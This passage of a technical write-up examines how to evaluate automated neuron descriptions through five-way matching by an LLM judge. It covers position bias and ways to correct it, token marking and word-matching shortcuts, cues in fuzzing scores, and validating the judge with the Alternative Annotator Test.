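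The smallest model certainly has the most position bias, but the trend beyond it is weak, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less bias. Averaged over the four settings, Qwen3-32B has a smaller gap (3.8 points) than the far larger DeepSeek-V4 (4.6) and GPT-5.2 (4.4), so a researcher can't assume that a judge is unbiased because it is big.

The second column also shows that adding solved examples to the prompt made the gap much larger for three of the models, perhaps because of the positions of the correct answers in those examples. Anyone who adds sample questions to a judge's prompt should vary the position of the correct answer.

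Order bias is probably stronger in five-way matching than in these exams, because option order affects models most when they are unsure. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options, and asked each question once per rotation of its options. The flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen option changed, fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a benchmark, the answers that changed were mostly those where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. A judge choosing among vague neuron descriptions will often find two of them about equally likely.

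### Whether reasoning removes the bias

According to Didenko and colleagues' summary, Zheng's team found that neither asking a model to reason step by step nor telling it that the options were in random order eliminated the bias. Li and colleagues found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap for six of their eight models, in one case from 12.1 points to 2.7. GPT-5.2's gap stayed the same and DeepSeek-V3.2's grew.

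Most of this disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Zheng's team tested models from 2023 and asked whether the bias disappeared, while Li's team tested much newer models and asked whether it shrank. A gap of 2.7 points is much smaller than one of 12.1, but it is still a bias. The teams also measured bias differently. Zheng's team used the standard deviation across letters, while Li's used the difference between the best and worst letters, which is always at least twice the standard deviation when there are four letters.

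Li and colleagues describe "thinking" models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias, based on two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias without thinking, and thinking lowered its accuracy. Step-by-step answers also stayed heavily biased in some other languages, with a gap of 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. This could matter for neurons that respond to text in several languages.

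The ROTATE judge writes one brief line of reasoning before its number, which is less than either kind of reasoning in these experiments. Its position bias could be inside or outside the range that Li and colleagues found. A few hundred questions, each asked five times with the target in a different position, would give a rough estimate of that bias.

### What bias does to matching accuracy

Suppose the judge picks the first option regardless of content with probability b, and otherwise picks the target with probability a. If the target's place is random, it comes first in a fifth of the questions, so

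accuracy = (1 − b)a + b/5

With a = 0.60 and b = 0.2, accuracy is 0.52. If the target always comes first, the last term is b instead of b/5 and accuracy rises to 0.68. The table adds a weaker method with a = 0.49 and a worthless one with a = 0.20.

| | Stronger method | Weaker method | Worthless method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 60% | 49% | 20% |
| Bias, target at a random place | 52% | 43% | 20% |
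| Bias, target always first | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| Bias, target never first | 48% | 39% | 16% |

Putting the options in random order keeps the worthless method at 20%, whichever positions the judge prefers. But the judge still gives some answers without regard to content, and these reduce the difference between the two useful methods from 11 points to 8.8, wherever the target is.

In this model, b is the difference between accuracy with the target first and accuracy with it anywhere else, so the gaps that Li and colleagues measured can serve as rough estimates of b. For most of the larger models they lie between 0.01 and 0.12, which makes b = 0.2 a pessimistic assumption. At b = 0.05, a true accuracy of 60% is measured as 58%. A researcher who has measured b can recover the true accuracy a with a = (accuracy − b/5)/(1 − b), where "accuracy" is the measured value.

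The correction fails if b differs between methods, as it might if vague descriptions leave the judge unsure more often, so each method needs its own estimate of b. With b = 0.1 for the stronger method and 0.3 for the weaker one, the scores are 56% and 40%, and bias has widened the difference from 11 points to nearly 16.

When Avrahamy and colleagues compared whole-neuron descriptions in pairs, they ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie unless the judge chose the same description twice. For the five-way task, they explain how they drew the distractors but not how they chose the target's position, which is second in their one sample question. Their released code should show whether they shuffled the options.

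Avrahamy and colleagues give a random baseline of 20% for all four combinations of model and layer. If the target always came first, even b = 0.05 would raise a worthless description's score to 24%. So if they measured the 20% figures, either the target's position varied or the judge had almost no bias for or against that position. If 20% is just the theoretical value, it isn't evidence about the order.

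A measured baseline well above 4% would also rule out one explanation of TopK-Iter's 4%, that the target was always in a position the judge rarely chose. The baseline's descriptions are also worthless, so the same position bias would have pulled its score down to about 4%.

### Rotation, voting and correction

One random order per question is enough to keep the chance level at 20%, and it requires no extra queries. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that a single order can also estimate average accuracy well. They tested models on 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams, then moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. Some models avoided option D, but scores from the original order, which spread the correct answers fairly evenly, were very close to the average over the four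 positions. With ROTATE's 100 texts per neuron, a researcher could get an even spread by putting the target in each of the five positions exactly 20 times.

Asking every question in all five rotations raises the number of calls from 10,000 to 50,000 for 100 neurons with 100 texts each. Averaging accuracy over the rotations gives the same expected accuracy as a random order, with less noise. It does not recover the accuracy lost to bias, because four of the five rotations still have a distractor in the favoured position.

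A majority vote can recover the lost accuracy, but only for some kinds of bias. Suppose first that the judge lapses at random, so that each call has a probability b of picking the first option regardless of what it says. Each description comes first in only one of the five rotations, so each lapse gives a vote to a different description. The judge's real choice always gets a vote from the rotation in which it comes first, plus one from each of the other four that has no lapse. It loses its lead only if the judge lapses in all four, which has probability b⁴, or 0.0016 for b = 0.2. The vote therefore brings accuracy back to almost 60%.

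Now suppose that the judge defaults to the first option on a fixed 20% of questions, perhaps those it cannot answer, and never does so on the rest. On those 20%, the five rotations give each description one vote. Breaking the tie at random gives the right answer a fifth of the time, so accuracy stays at 52%. The ties are still useful because they identify the questions on which the judge chose by position.

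Ok and colleagues offer a way to tell these cases apart. They take the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each place, and prove that over a full set of rotations it is the product of two numbers:

standard deviation of all shares = flip rate × positional skew

The positional skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only for questions on which the answer changed. Only these questions can make the shares uneven. If the judge picks the same description every time, its answers are spread evenly across the positions, because that description appears in each position once.

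In both cases above, the first place gets 36% of the answers and the others get 16% each, a standard deviation of 0.08. With random lapses, an answer changes whenever at least one of four rotations has a lapse, so the flip rate is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the skew is 0.14. With a fixed set of difficult questions, the flip rate is 20% and the skew is 0.4. The flip rate can therefore show whether voting would help, which the overall share of answers at each place can't. Since real models change their answers mostly on questions where they are unsure, voting will probably recover less than the random-lapse model predicts.

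Another remedy is to estimate the model's bias toward each label and divide it out of the probabilities. PriDe, from Zheng's team, estimates this bias from a small share of the questions, such as 5%. If those questions are asked with five rotations of the options and the rest with one order, the average is 1.2 calls per question. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a two-call method that asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option, and picks the option with the largest product. Without any remedy, accuracy varied by 16.7 points with the letter of the correct answer. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points and the reversal method to 8.2.

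PriDe made the answers that changed between rotations less skewed, but almost as many still changed. The reversal method reduced their number by about a third. It also reduced the share of model pairs whose ranking depended on the order from 15.4% to 10.6%, while PriDe left that share unchanged. But many of the answers that stopped changing under the reversal method were wrong. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

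Reversing five options swaps the first with the fifth and the second with the fourth but leaves the third in place, so it doesn't correct for a preference for the middle. Rotation avoids this problem, but two adjacent options stay adjacent in four of the five rotations. Jeong and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku chose the distractor most similar to the correct answer more often when the two were next to each other. A researcher who uses hard distractors should therefore shuffle the list before rotating it.

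PriDe and the reversal product both need the probability of each label, which commercial services rarely provide. Even when they do, a judge that has just written "Description 2 best matches" will give nearly all the probability to 2, so dividing by its mild general preference for certain labels won't change the answer. For judges that reason first, changing the order of the descriptions is more practical.

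SCOPE, Jeong and colleagues' method, instead changes where the correct answer goes. It sends the model many prompts with no meaningful content, records which positions it picks, and then puts the correct answer more often in the positions it picks least. When Jeong and colleagues moved the correct answers to the positions Claude 3 Haiku picked least often, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67% to 53%. In five-way matching, however, this method would shift the chance level away from 20%. Suppose a judge with no evidence picks the first position 40% of the time and the others 15% each. If the target's position is drawn in inverse proportion to these figures, a worthless description would score 17%, and a different judge would have a different baseline.

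| Remedy | Calls per question | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | Chance level | Accuracy lost to bias |
| Average of five rotations | 5 | Chance level, some noise | Accuracy lost to bias |
| Vote over five rotations | 5 | Random lapses | Questions on which the judge always follows the order |
| Correction by estimated preferences | About 1.2 | Lean towards particular labels | Most answers that change with the order |
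| Inverse placement | 1, plus the empty prompts | Lucky hits at favoured places | A chance level below 20% |

If the budget allows several calls per question, using different orders is better than repeating the same one. Didenko and colleagues report an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared the two at equal cost. GPT-4's agreement with the reference judgements was 62.5% with varied orders and 60.9% with repeated samples, and ChatGPT's was 58.7% and 55.6%. The differences are small, but both favour varied orders. For five-way matching, a sensible compromise is to use one random order for every question and all five rotations for a few hundred questions from each method, which gives estimates of b and the flip rate.

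### Reading the judge's reply

A language model writes from left to right, so a reason can affect the choice only if it comes before the number. The ROTATE format puts the reason first, which creates a small parsing problem because the reason may also contain numbers. In the sample reply from Avrahamy and colleagues, the only number is the correct one, but a program that took the first number it found would misread a reply such as "Description 1 is about riding, so 3 fits better". The program should read only the final line, and accept it only if it contains a single number from 1 to 5.

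A rule this strict can be unfair to weaker judges. Lelièvre and colleagues asked for a single letter and found that their first program marked small models down for formatting. They changed it to accept replies such as "Answer: A" and excluded any model with more than 5% unreadable replies. Ok and colleagues took the last explicit answer in a reasoned reply or, if there was none, the last standalone letter. They kept a question only if the model gave a readable answer in every order.

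Each way of treating unreadable replies has a drawback. If 5% of replies are unreadable, counting them as wrong lowers a score of 60% to 57% and the chance level from 20% to 19%. Dropping them avoids this, but it may remove the hardest questions, and more of them for one method than for another. A third option is to ask again and, if that fails, give the description a fifth of a point, which keeps the chance level at 20%. Under any of these rules, researchers should report the share of unreadable replies beside each method's score.

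### Letting the judge decline

The ROTATE judge must choose one of the five options, even if none fits. This keeps the chance level at 20%, but the judge's answer doesn't distinguish a good match from the least bad of five poor ones. Adding a sixth option, "none of these", would let the judge make that distinction.

In the earlier case, the target fits 68% of the texts, each distractor fits 10%, and the expected score is 60%. A perfect judge with a "none" option would choose that option for 21% of the texts. The score would fall to 56%, because the judge would lose the 4 points it had gained from lucky guesses on texts that none of the descriptions fitted.

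The drawback of a "none" option is that a worthless description no longer scores 20%. If the description and the four distractors each fit 10% of texts, it scores 8%, and if each fits 20%, it scores 13%. Real judges also differ in how readily they choose "none", much as detection has a problem with scoring models that answer yes too easily. A cautious judge would lower every method's score, and methods with vague descriptions might lose the most. The position of "none" in the list could also affect how often the judge chooses it, as with any other option.

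A researcher can avoid most of this by keeping the forced choice and adding a third line to the reply, where the judge says whether the chosen description fits the marked word. The forced choice gives a score with a known chance level, and the added line shows how many correct choices the judge made only because the other descriptions fit worse. The researcher can check how strict the judge is by including some questions with five random distractors and no target. If the judge says the chosen description fits in most of these, it is too lenient for the added line to be of much use.

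## Marking the most activating token

A neuron's activation changes from token to token, so explaining why it fired means explaining why it did so at a particular token. In a ROTATE question, double asterisks mark the token where the activation peaked, so the judge can see it. The rest of the text may cover several subjects unrelated to the peak.

The marked token also determines which description is correct, because Avrahamy and colleagues measure each channel's response at that token by taking the dot product of the channel with the model's internal vector. Another token in the same text could have a different correct description, so without the mark a question may have more than one reasonable answer.

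### A neuron that fires on "the"

In Avrahamy and colleagues' head-to-head test, a judge chooses between two descriptions of a whole neuron. In one text they print, a ship's passenger writes "We just cruised on her to the Panama Canal last week!" and goes on to praise a head waiter in the Posh Dining Room. A neuron in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked on the word "the" just before "Posh". One description of the neuron began with the definite article and continued with a long list of themes. The other was "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation". The passage names a canal, a room and a waiter, but the marked word isn't a proper noun, and the judge chose the description with the definite article.

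Now suppose the same text appeared in a five-way question with these options:

1. Ships and sea travel
2. The definite article
3. Restaurants and food
4. Praise for good service
5. Code for graphical interfaces

If no token is marked, options 1, 3 and 4 all fit. Option 2 fits too, but it would fit almost any English text, so a sensible judge would pass over it. When "the" is marked, option 2 is the only good answer.

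The mark matters less when no distractor fits the passage, because the judge can then find the target by elimination. But it still helps on average. If a random distractor fits something in the passage 20% of the time but fits the marked token only 5% of the time, the mark raises the ceiling on accuracy from 67% to 90%, by the earlier formula for distractors that also fit.

The mark also shows where the relevant text ends. Gemma and Llama process text from left to right, so the activation at "the" depends only on that word and the words before it. "Posh Dining Room" and the waiter's name come later and can't have contributed. The ROTATE prompt doesn't explain this to the judge, so the judge could base its choice on words that had no effect on the neuron.

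### When the peak is arbitrary

Some neurons respond to the topic of a whole passage, such as a holiday. Suppose the activation of one such neuron rises to about 2 once the narrator mentions a cruise, stays there, and happens to reach its maximum of 2.3 on "last" in "last week". The target description is "accounts of holidays and cruises", and one of the distractors is "time expressions such as last week and yesterday". A judge that relies on the mark will choose the time expressions and get the question wrong, even though the target description is accurate, because the mark doesn't show that a dozen other tokens had activations almost as high.

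*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives some idea of how common such components are. It found that high-level semantic features made up 17.2% of an ordinary SAE, trained on single tokens, and 34.8% of one trained on averages over chunks of text. These figures are only a rough guide for neurons, because they describe SAE features and not all high-level features peak on arbitrary words.

The marked token can be uninformative, as in one case from the head-to-head test where the neuron peaked on the double colon in a line of C++ code. Both descriptions were mainly about sleep, and neither mentioned double colons. The judge preferred the one from ROTATE, which also included code snippets, so it probably relied on the rest of the text.

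Marking more tokens would reduce the problem. The head-to-head prompt gives the activation in brackets beside every strongly activating token, and EleutherAI has an option to mark every token above a chosen fraction of the text's peak activation. In the holiday example, nearly everything after "cruised" would be marked, and the judge could see that "last" was only one of many activating tokens.

### Words shared with the description

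The mark means the judge can easily choose an answer by looking for the marked word among the options. The language model that writes ROTATE's channel descriptions receives up to five texts and a list of the 50 vocabulary tokens that line up most closely with the channel, so it may well quote some of those tokens. In the sample question about "wasn't", the target description quotes the marked word and the judge's reasoning repeats it, so the judge could have given the same answer without understanding the sentence.

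In Gemma, the method itself makes this overlap more likely. Let x be the model's internal vector at the marked token. It is roughly the sum of the token's own embedding e, the vector that stands for the token when the model first reads it, and everything that earlier layers have added, r. For a channel v,

v · x = v · e + v · r

Gemma uses the same token vectors for input and for prediction. Apart from scaling and normalisation, v · e is therefore the marked token's score in the channel's vocabulary list. A channel with the marked token near the top of its list is more likely to become the target, and its description comes partly from that list. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate vectors, so the effect should be weaker there. ROTATE scored somewhat higher in Gemma (55% and 60% in two layers) than in Llama (55% and 49%), but this is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

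Word matching alone could produce scores like these. Suppose a program picks the option that contains the marked word and guesses if none does. If the target contains the word in a share h of questions and the distractors never do, the program's accuracy is

h + (1 − h)/5

This is 60%, the top of ROTATE's range, when h is 0.5, and 49%, the bottom of that range, when h is 0.36. If each distractor also contained the word 5% of the time, the program would score 53% when h is 0.5.

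No published experiment seems to have measured how much of the five-way score comes from shared words. The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. In three of the four head-to-head examples that Avrahamy and colleagues print, the winning description contains the marked word or a closely related word. The marked words in these three are the definite article, "player" and "poem", and the winning descriptions for the last two cover media players and poetic forms. But the examples are selected, and a correct description of a neuron that fires on "poem" would naturally relate to poems.

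The five-way scores for SAE features suggest that vocabulary lists don't help much by themselves. Avrahamy and colleagues tested two sets of descriptions for the same features. A language model wrote the first set from vocabulary lists and texts, as it did for ROTATE's channels. The second set came from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects descriptions of SAE features, and GPT-4 wrote it from activating texts alone. The first set scored 36% to 42%, while the Neuronpedia set scored 41% to 49% and was 1 to 7 points higher in every layer tested. If quoting tokens from vocabulary lists reliably raised scores, the first set should have scored higher. Different models wrote the two sets, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lists. TopK-Iter is another counterexample, because its components are only lists of 50 vocabulary tokens and it scored 4%.

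### When matching words is enough

For some neurons, the judge is right to match on the word alone. If a neuron fires on "until" in any sentence, "the word until" is a complete description, and the judge needs no context to recognise it. Matching on the word becomes a shortcut when the neuron also depends on context. If a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the judge would match "don't **stop**" to "the word stop" as easily as to the full description, so omitting the condition would not lower the description's score.

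EleutherAI tests whether SAE features need context to activate. It first selects features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then puts each of these tokens among 19 random ones, twice per token, and checks how often the feature still activates. It tested odd-numbered layers of GPT-2, and a substantial share of features in the earlier ones still activated in the scrambled text. A researcher could run the same test on neurons and report five-way accuracy separately for those that need context and those that don't.

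Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show how much a score can depend on single tokens. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing about context, and its features tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens. In the larger models, these features still had fuzzing scores close to those of features from the trained model. Scores fell almost to chance only when each occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so that a feature could no longer respond to a particular token. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the fuzzing scores didn't reflect this.

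### Marks that give away the answer in fuzzing

In fuzzing, a program can use the marks to find the answer without using the description or the words. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small. Each feature had 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones, all with marks. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts, so guessing gives 0.5.

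The activating texts were 17-token extracts cut around the feature's peak activation, which fell on the centre token in 91.3% of them. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models given the descriptions averaged 0.838 over 1,001 runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.812.

The number of marks was almost as revealing, and a rule that used only this number scored 0.969. Activating texts had marks on every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, an average of 1.9 tokens. To decide how many marks to add to the non-activating texts, the software counted all active tokens, however weak, which gave an average of 3.6.

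Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong inference would mainly affect the centre rule, since the count rule doesn't depend on where the marks fall in non-activating texts. The code resets its random number generator before marking each of these texts, so the marks fall in the same places every time, and those places almost never include the centre. If the marks fell at random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would cover the centre about 21% of the time. The centre rule would then score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant.

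Other data sets had different cues. For 12 features of Gemma-2-2B, the stored extracts were 127 tokens long and the peak could be anywhere in them, so the centre rule scored only 0.552. The count rule, however, scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of EleutherAI's software always marks the same position in non-activating texts, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Simulation has no marks, but OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, while GPT-4's simulations, based on the descriptions, averaged 0.160.

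These results don't mean that the language models used the cues. They still said yes to 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts without a mark on the centre token, and they rejected all five non-activating texts that had one. They may have made some use of the number of marks, since their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the count rule did well, but that could also be because sharply firing features are easier for both the models and the rule.

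Chen also tested whether centring the extracts changed which features scored best. Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, scored 49 features by simulation on the stored extracts and again on longer ones cut at random offsets. The scores on the stored extracts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with the scores on the new extracts and 0.512 with those of a rule that always predicts activity at the centre. If centring had determined the ranking, the second correlation should have been higher than the first. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the new extracts, though these also differed in length and in their mix of texts.

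The study didn't show that the cue reorders features. It couldn't rule out a smaller effect, because it covered one scorer and 49 features. When Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings, the test reliably detected centring's influence only when centring had a weight of at least 0.7.

A general limit applies to any rule that looks only at the marks. Suppose it answers "yes" with probability q₊ on activating texts and q₋ on the others. Its balanced accuracy is

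½(1 + q₊ − q₋) ≤ ½(1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of text give to any pattern of marks. A score of 0.979 requires a TV of at least 0.958, so the patterns of marks in the stored runs hardly overlapped. If both kinds of text had the same distribution of marks, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score exactly 0.5. One way to achieve this is to give each non-activating text the marks of a random activating text of the same length for the same feature. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test such a data set.

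### What carries over to five-way matching

In fuzzing, the judge has to distinguish between texts that are marked differently. A five-way question has only one text, so all five options share the same mark. If the target is placed at random among the options, any rule that chooses an option number using only the position or count of the marks will be right 20% of the time. The mark can reveal the answer only through its relation to the wording of the options.

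Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can reach without the description. For five-way matching, the equivalent is a program that only matches the marked word to the options. It needs no calls to a language model, so it costs almost nothing to run. It should ignore capitalization and word endings, so that "riding" matches "ride". If the judge scored 60% and the program 25%, shared words couldn't explain much of the judge's success, but if the program scored 55%, the judge might be doing little more than matching words.

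Shared words become a bigger problem if someone optimises for the score. Chen trained a small scoring model on the stored extracts of 360 features, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. An identical model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that. In the same way, a description writer trained to raise five-way accuracy could learn to fill its descriptions with words that are likely to be marked, whether or not they help a human reader.

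In the Gemma runs, an average of 9.2 tokens per activating extract had at least 30% of the peak activation. Double asterisks around only the most activating token would leave about eight of these unmarked, and some of them might show the pattern more clearly.

### Tests without marks

Detection gives the judge whole texts with no marks. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) uses this kind of test for SAE features of diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The model that writes the descriptions sees which tokens activate the feature and how strongly, but the judge does not. The judge therefore cannot compare a marked word with the description, and a description with the right topic but the wrong word can still pass.

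Jev's results suggest that marks make little difference to overall accuracy. On 50 features from GPT-2 small, its balanced accuracy was 0.803 in detection, which doesn't use marks, and 0.797 in fuzzing, which does. Marks may still change the scores of individual features. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

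Removing the marks may not hide the most activating token. SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, uses unmarked extracts of 21 tokens, but Chen found that the most activating token was in the centre of 180 out of 200 extracts. A judge could use this pattern to find the token without a mark. Cutting the texts at random offsets would remove this clue from an unmarked version of five-way matching.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes a version of fuzzing that hides some of the tokens instead of marking them. The scoring model can't match a hidden word to the description, so it has to predict from the description and the surrounding text whether each hidden token would activate the feature.

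### Controls for the mark

A researcher can find out what the mark contributes by repeating the questions with one change at a time, keeping the options in the same order. Four changes are especially useful.

| Change | If accuracy stays the same | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | The text is enough to identify the target | The judge needs to know which word matters |
| Mark on a random token | The judge sets aside a mark that doesn't fit | The judge depends on the correct mark or follows a wrong one |
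| Marked token without its context | The judge doesn't need the context | The judge uses the surrounding text |
| Options reworded to avoid the token | The judge doesn't need shared words | Some matches relied on shared words, or the new wording lost detail |

Accuracy could also rise without the mark. This would suggest that many of the neurons respond to whole passages and that marking their most activating tokens misleads the judge. If the mark is removed, the prompt also has to change, because it would otherwise refer to asterisks that aren't there.

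The random mark is informative only in comparison with no mark. Suppose accuracy is 45% with no mark. If it stays at 45% with a random mark, the judge is ignoring the wrong mark. If it drops to 30%, the wrong mark is making the judge miss questions it could otherwise get right. The random token should be of a similar kind to the real one, since a mark on "the" may look less convincing than a mark on "cruised". A stricter test is to mark a word that fits one of the distractors. In the ship passage, moving the mark from "the" to "cruised" should make a judge that follows marks choose "ships and sea travel".

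In the third control, the judge sees only "**wasn't**" and the five options. If it does as well as with the full sentence, the score provides no evidence about any part of a description that concerns context. This is not a problem for a neuron that passes EleutherAI's scrambling test, because its activation depends only on the token. For other neurons, the distractors are too easy to test whether the description gets the context right. The opposite version keeps the sentence and replaces the marked word with a blank. If the judge still finds the target, it must be using the surrounding text or the options themselves, and a choices-only control can distinguish the two.

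Rewording needs the most care. "Contractions such as wasn't, didn't and can't" could become "shortened verb forms that include a negative". The researcher has to reword all five options in the same style, or the target will stand out as the only one without examples. Some descriptions can't be reworded without the token. ROTATE found a channel in Gemma for the letters "gl", and any paraphrase would have to spell them out. A second rewording that keeps the token shows how much accuracy falls from paraphrasing alone, and only the further fall when the token is removed is evidence of word matching.

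The results are most useful together. Suppose a judge scores 60% on the original questions and 58% on the marked token alone. If it also scores 57% with reworded options, it can identify what kind of word the neuron responds to, though it may not be able to identify the context. If its score instead falls to 35% with reworded options but stays near 60% with the paraphrase that keeps the token, the judge was mostly matching words.

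These controls need only 1,000 questions per version, using ten texts from each of 100 neurons. The four changes therefore take 4,000 calls, compared with 10,000 for the main test. Because every version uses the same questions, only answers that switch between right and wrong add noise to the comparison. If 20% of answers switch, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, and somewhat more if the switches cluster in particular neurons. That is small enough to detect a drop of 5 points.

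## How far the judge and the score can be relied on

Researchers write neuron descriptions for people, but in five-way matching a language model reads them. A high score is of little use if people would choose differently from the model, or if the score depends on which judge or sample of neurons was used. Avrahamy and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators, using a statistical test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

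### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues compare the judge with each human annotator in turn. The judge could take an annotator's place if it agrees with the other annotators about as well as that annotator does. Counting how often the judge and a person give the same answer would be simpler, but people also disagree with one another, so it is hard to say how much agreement would be enough.

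At least three people answer the same questions. The researcher leaves out one of them and scores both that person and the judge. Each one's score on a question is the share of the remaining people who chose the same answer. Suppose students A and B choose description 2, student C chooses description 4, and the judge chooses 2. If the researcher leaves out C, the judge scores 1 and C scores 0, because A and B both chose 2.

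| Student left out | Choices of the other two | Student's score | Judge's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| B | 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| C | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | Judge wins |

The judge's advantage probability over a student, ρ_f, is the share of questions on which the judge scores at least as high as the student. The student's advantage probability, ρ_h, is the share on which the student scores at least as high as the judge. A tie counts towards both, so the two probabilities usually add up to more than 1.

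Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test gives it an allowance, ε. The null hypothesis for each student is that the judge trails by at least this much, or ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε. With n questions, the test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n)

Here d is 1 for a question the student wins, −1 for one the judge wins and 0 for a tie, and d̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of d. If t is negative enough, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis for that student. Testing several students makes a chance rejection more likely, so Calderon and colleagues also apply a correction that tightens the thresholds. The winning rate, ω, is the share of students for whom the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

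Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. When they varied ε for four models on ten datasets, almost every model failed on almost every dataset with ε below 0.05 and passed on almost every dataset with ε above 0.3.

### The result for the five-way judge

Three graduate students in natural language processing each answered 50 five-way questions for Avrahamy and colleagues, under the same protocol as the judge, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. With ε = 0.15, the average advantage probability was 0.89 for the judge and 0.81 for the students. The winning rate was 2/3, so the judge passed.

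The averages, 0.89 and 0.81, include ties. A student won outright in 11% of the comparisons (1 − 0.89), the judge won outright in 19% (1 − 0.81), and the other 70% were ties.

For a student with exactly these figures, d̄ is −0.08 and s is about 0.55. This gives t = (−0.08 − 0.15)/(0.55/√50) = −3.0, with a p-value of about 0.002, so the judge clearly did not trail by 15 points. Without the allowance, t would be −1.0 and the p-value about 0.15. Fifty questions are enough to show that the judge was not much worse than a typical student, but not that it was better.

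The winning rate also shows that the students differed. The judge did not beat the third student's threshold, so with a similar s it was at best about level with that student. Its average lead of 8 points must have come from the other two. With three annotators, ω can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so 2/3 is the lowest passing result. The judge would have failed if one more student had matched it as closely as the third did.

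Avrahamy and colleagues also validated Gemini-3-Flash, the judge in their head-to-head comparisons of whole-neuron descriptions. Its average lead was only about 1 point (0.897 against 0.885), but it passed the threshold for all three annotators. About 78% of the comparisons were ties, and more ties make s smaller, which reduces the lead needed to pass. The winning rate therefore shouldn't be used to rank the two judges.

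Fifty questions is at the low end of what Calderon and colleagues recommend. With ε = 0.2, the best model for each dataset usually began to pass before 100 questions, and in half the datasets before 50. With ε = 0.1, it typically needed twice as many. A small sample mostly makes a good judge more likely to fail, so the sample size isn't a reason to dismiss a pass.

The result supports using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in place of one more annotator like these students, if a small loss of agreement is acceptable. It doesn't show that either the students or the judge chose the right descriptions.

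### Agreement without an answer key

The Alternative Annotator Test does not use the target description. Calderon and colleagues designed it for tasks with no known correct answer, where the other annotators' choices are the best available standard. If the judge and all the annotators chose the same distractor, every comparison would be a tie and the judge would pass.

The advantage probabilities would also be high if the judge and all three students chose at random among the five descriptions. The two students who remain after one is left out would agree 20% of the time. When they agree, the judge and the left-out student tie with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. When they disagree, the probability is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Overall, 55% of the comparisons are ties, and both advantage probabilities are 0.78. With enough questions, this judge would pass, because it is as good as the students it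 would replace. With 50 questions, it would usually fail, because the results would be too noisy.

The students in the ROTATE validation were probably not guessing, since 70% of the comparisons were ties. But very different levels of accuracy could produce that figure:

- If everyone chose the target on a third of the questions and guessed on the rest, 70% of the comparisons would be ties and each person would be right 47% of the time.
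- If each person independently had an 80% chance of choosing the target on every question, and otherwise chose a random distractor, 71% of the comparisons would be ties.

These models leave out the judge's small lead, but they show that the published figures aren't enough to work out how often the students chose the target. Avrahamy and colleagues could calculate this from the answers they already have. This matters because if the students were right 80% of the time and the judge 55%, the descriptions would be better than the main scores suggest.

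A good estimate of human accuracy would need more than 50 questions. If a student scored 55%, the standard error would be √(0.55 × 0.45/50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 69%, which covers all of ROTATE's main scores and most of those for SAE features.

People and models can also make the same mistake. A student and a model might both choose a description only because it quotes the marked word, and their agreement would then be no evidence that the description gets the context right.

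### Testing each method separately

The judge has to be reliable for every method it compares. If it is as accurate as a person on ROTATE's descriptions but often makes mistakes on descriptions of SAE features that a person would not, ROTATE's lead will be larger than with human readers. A single validation on a mixture of questions from different methods could miss this.

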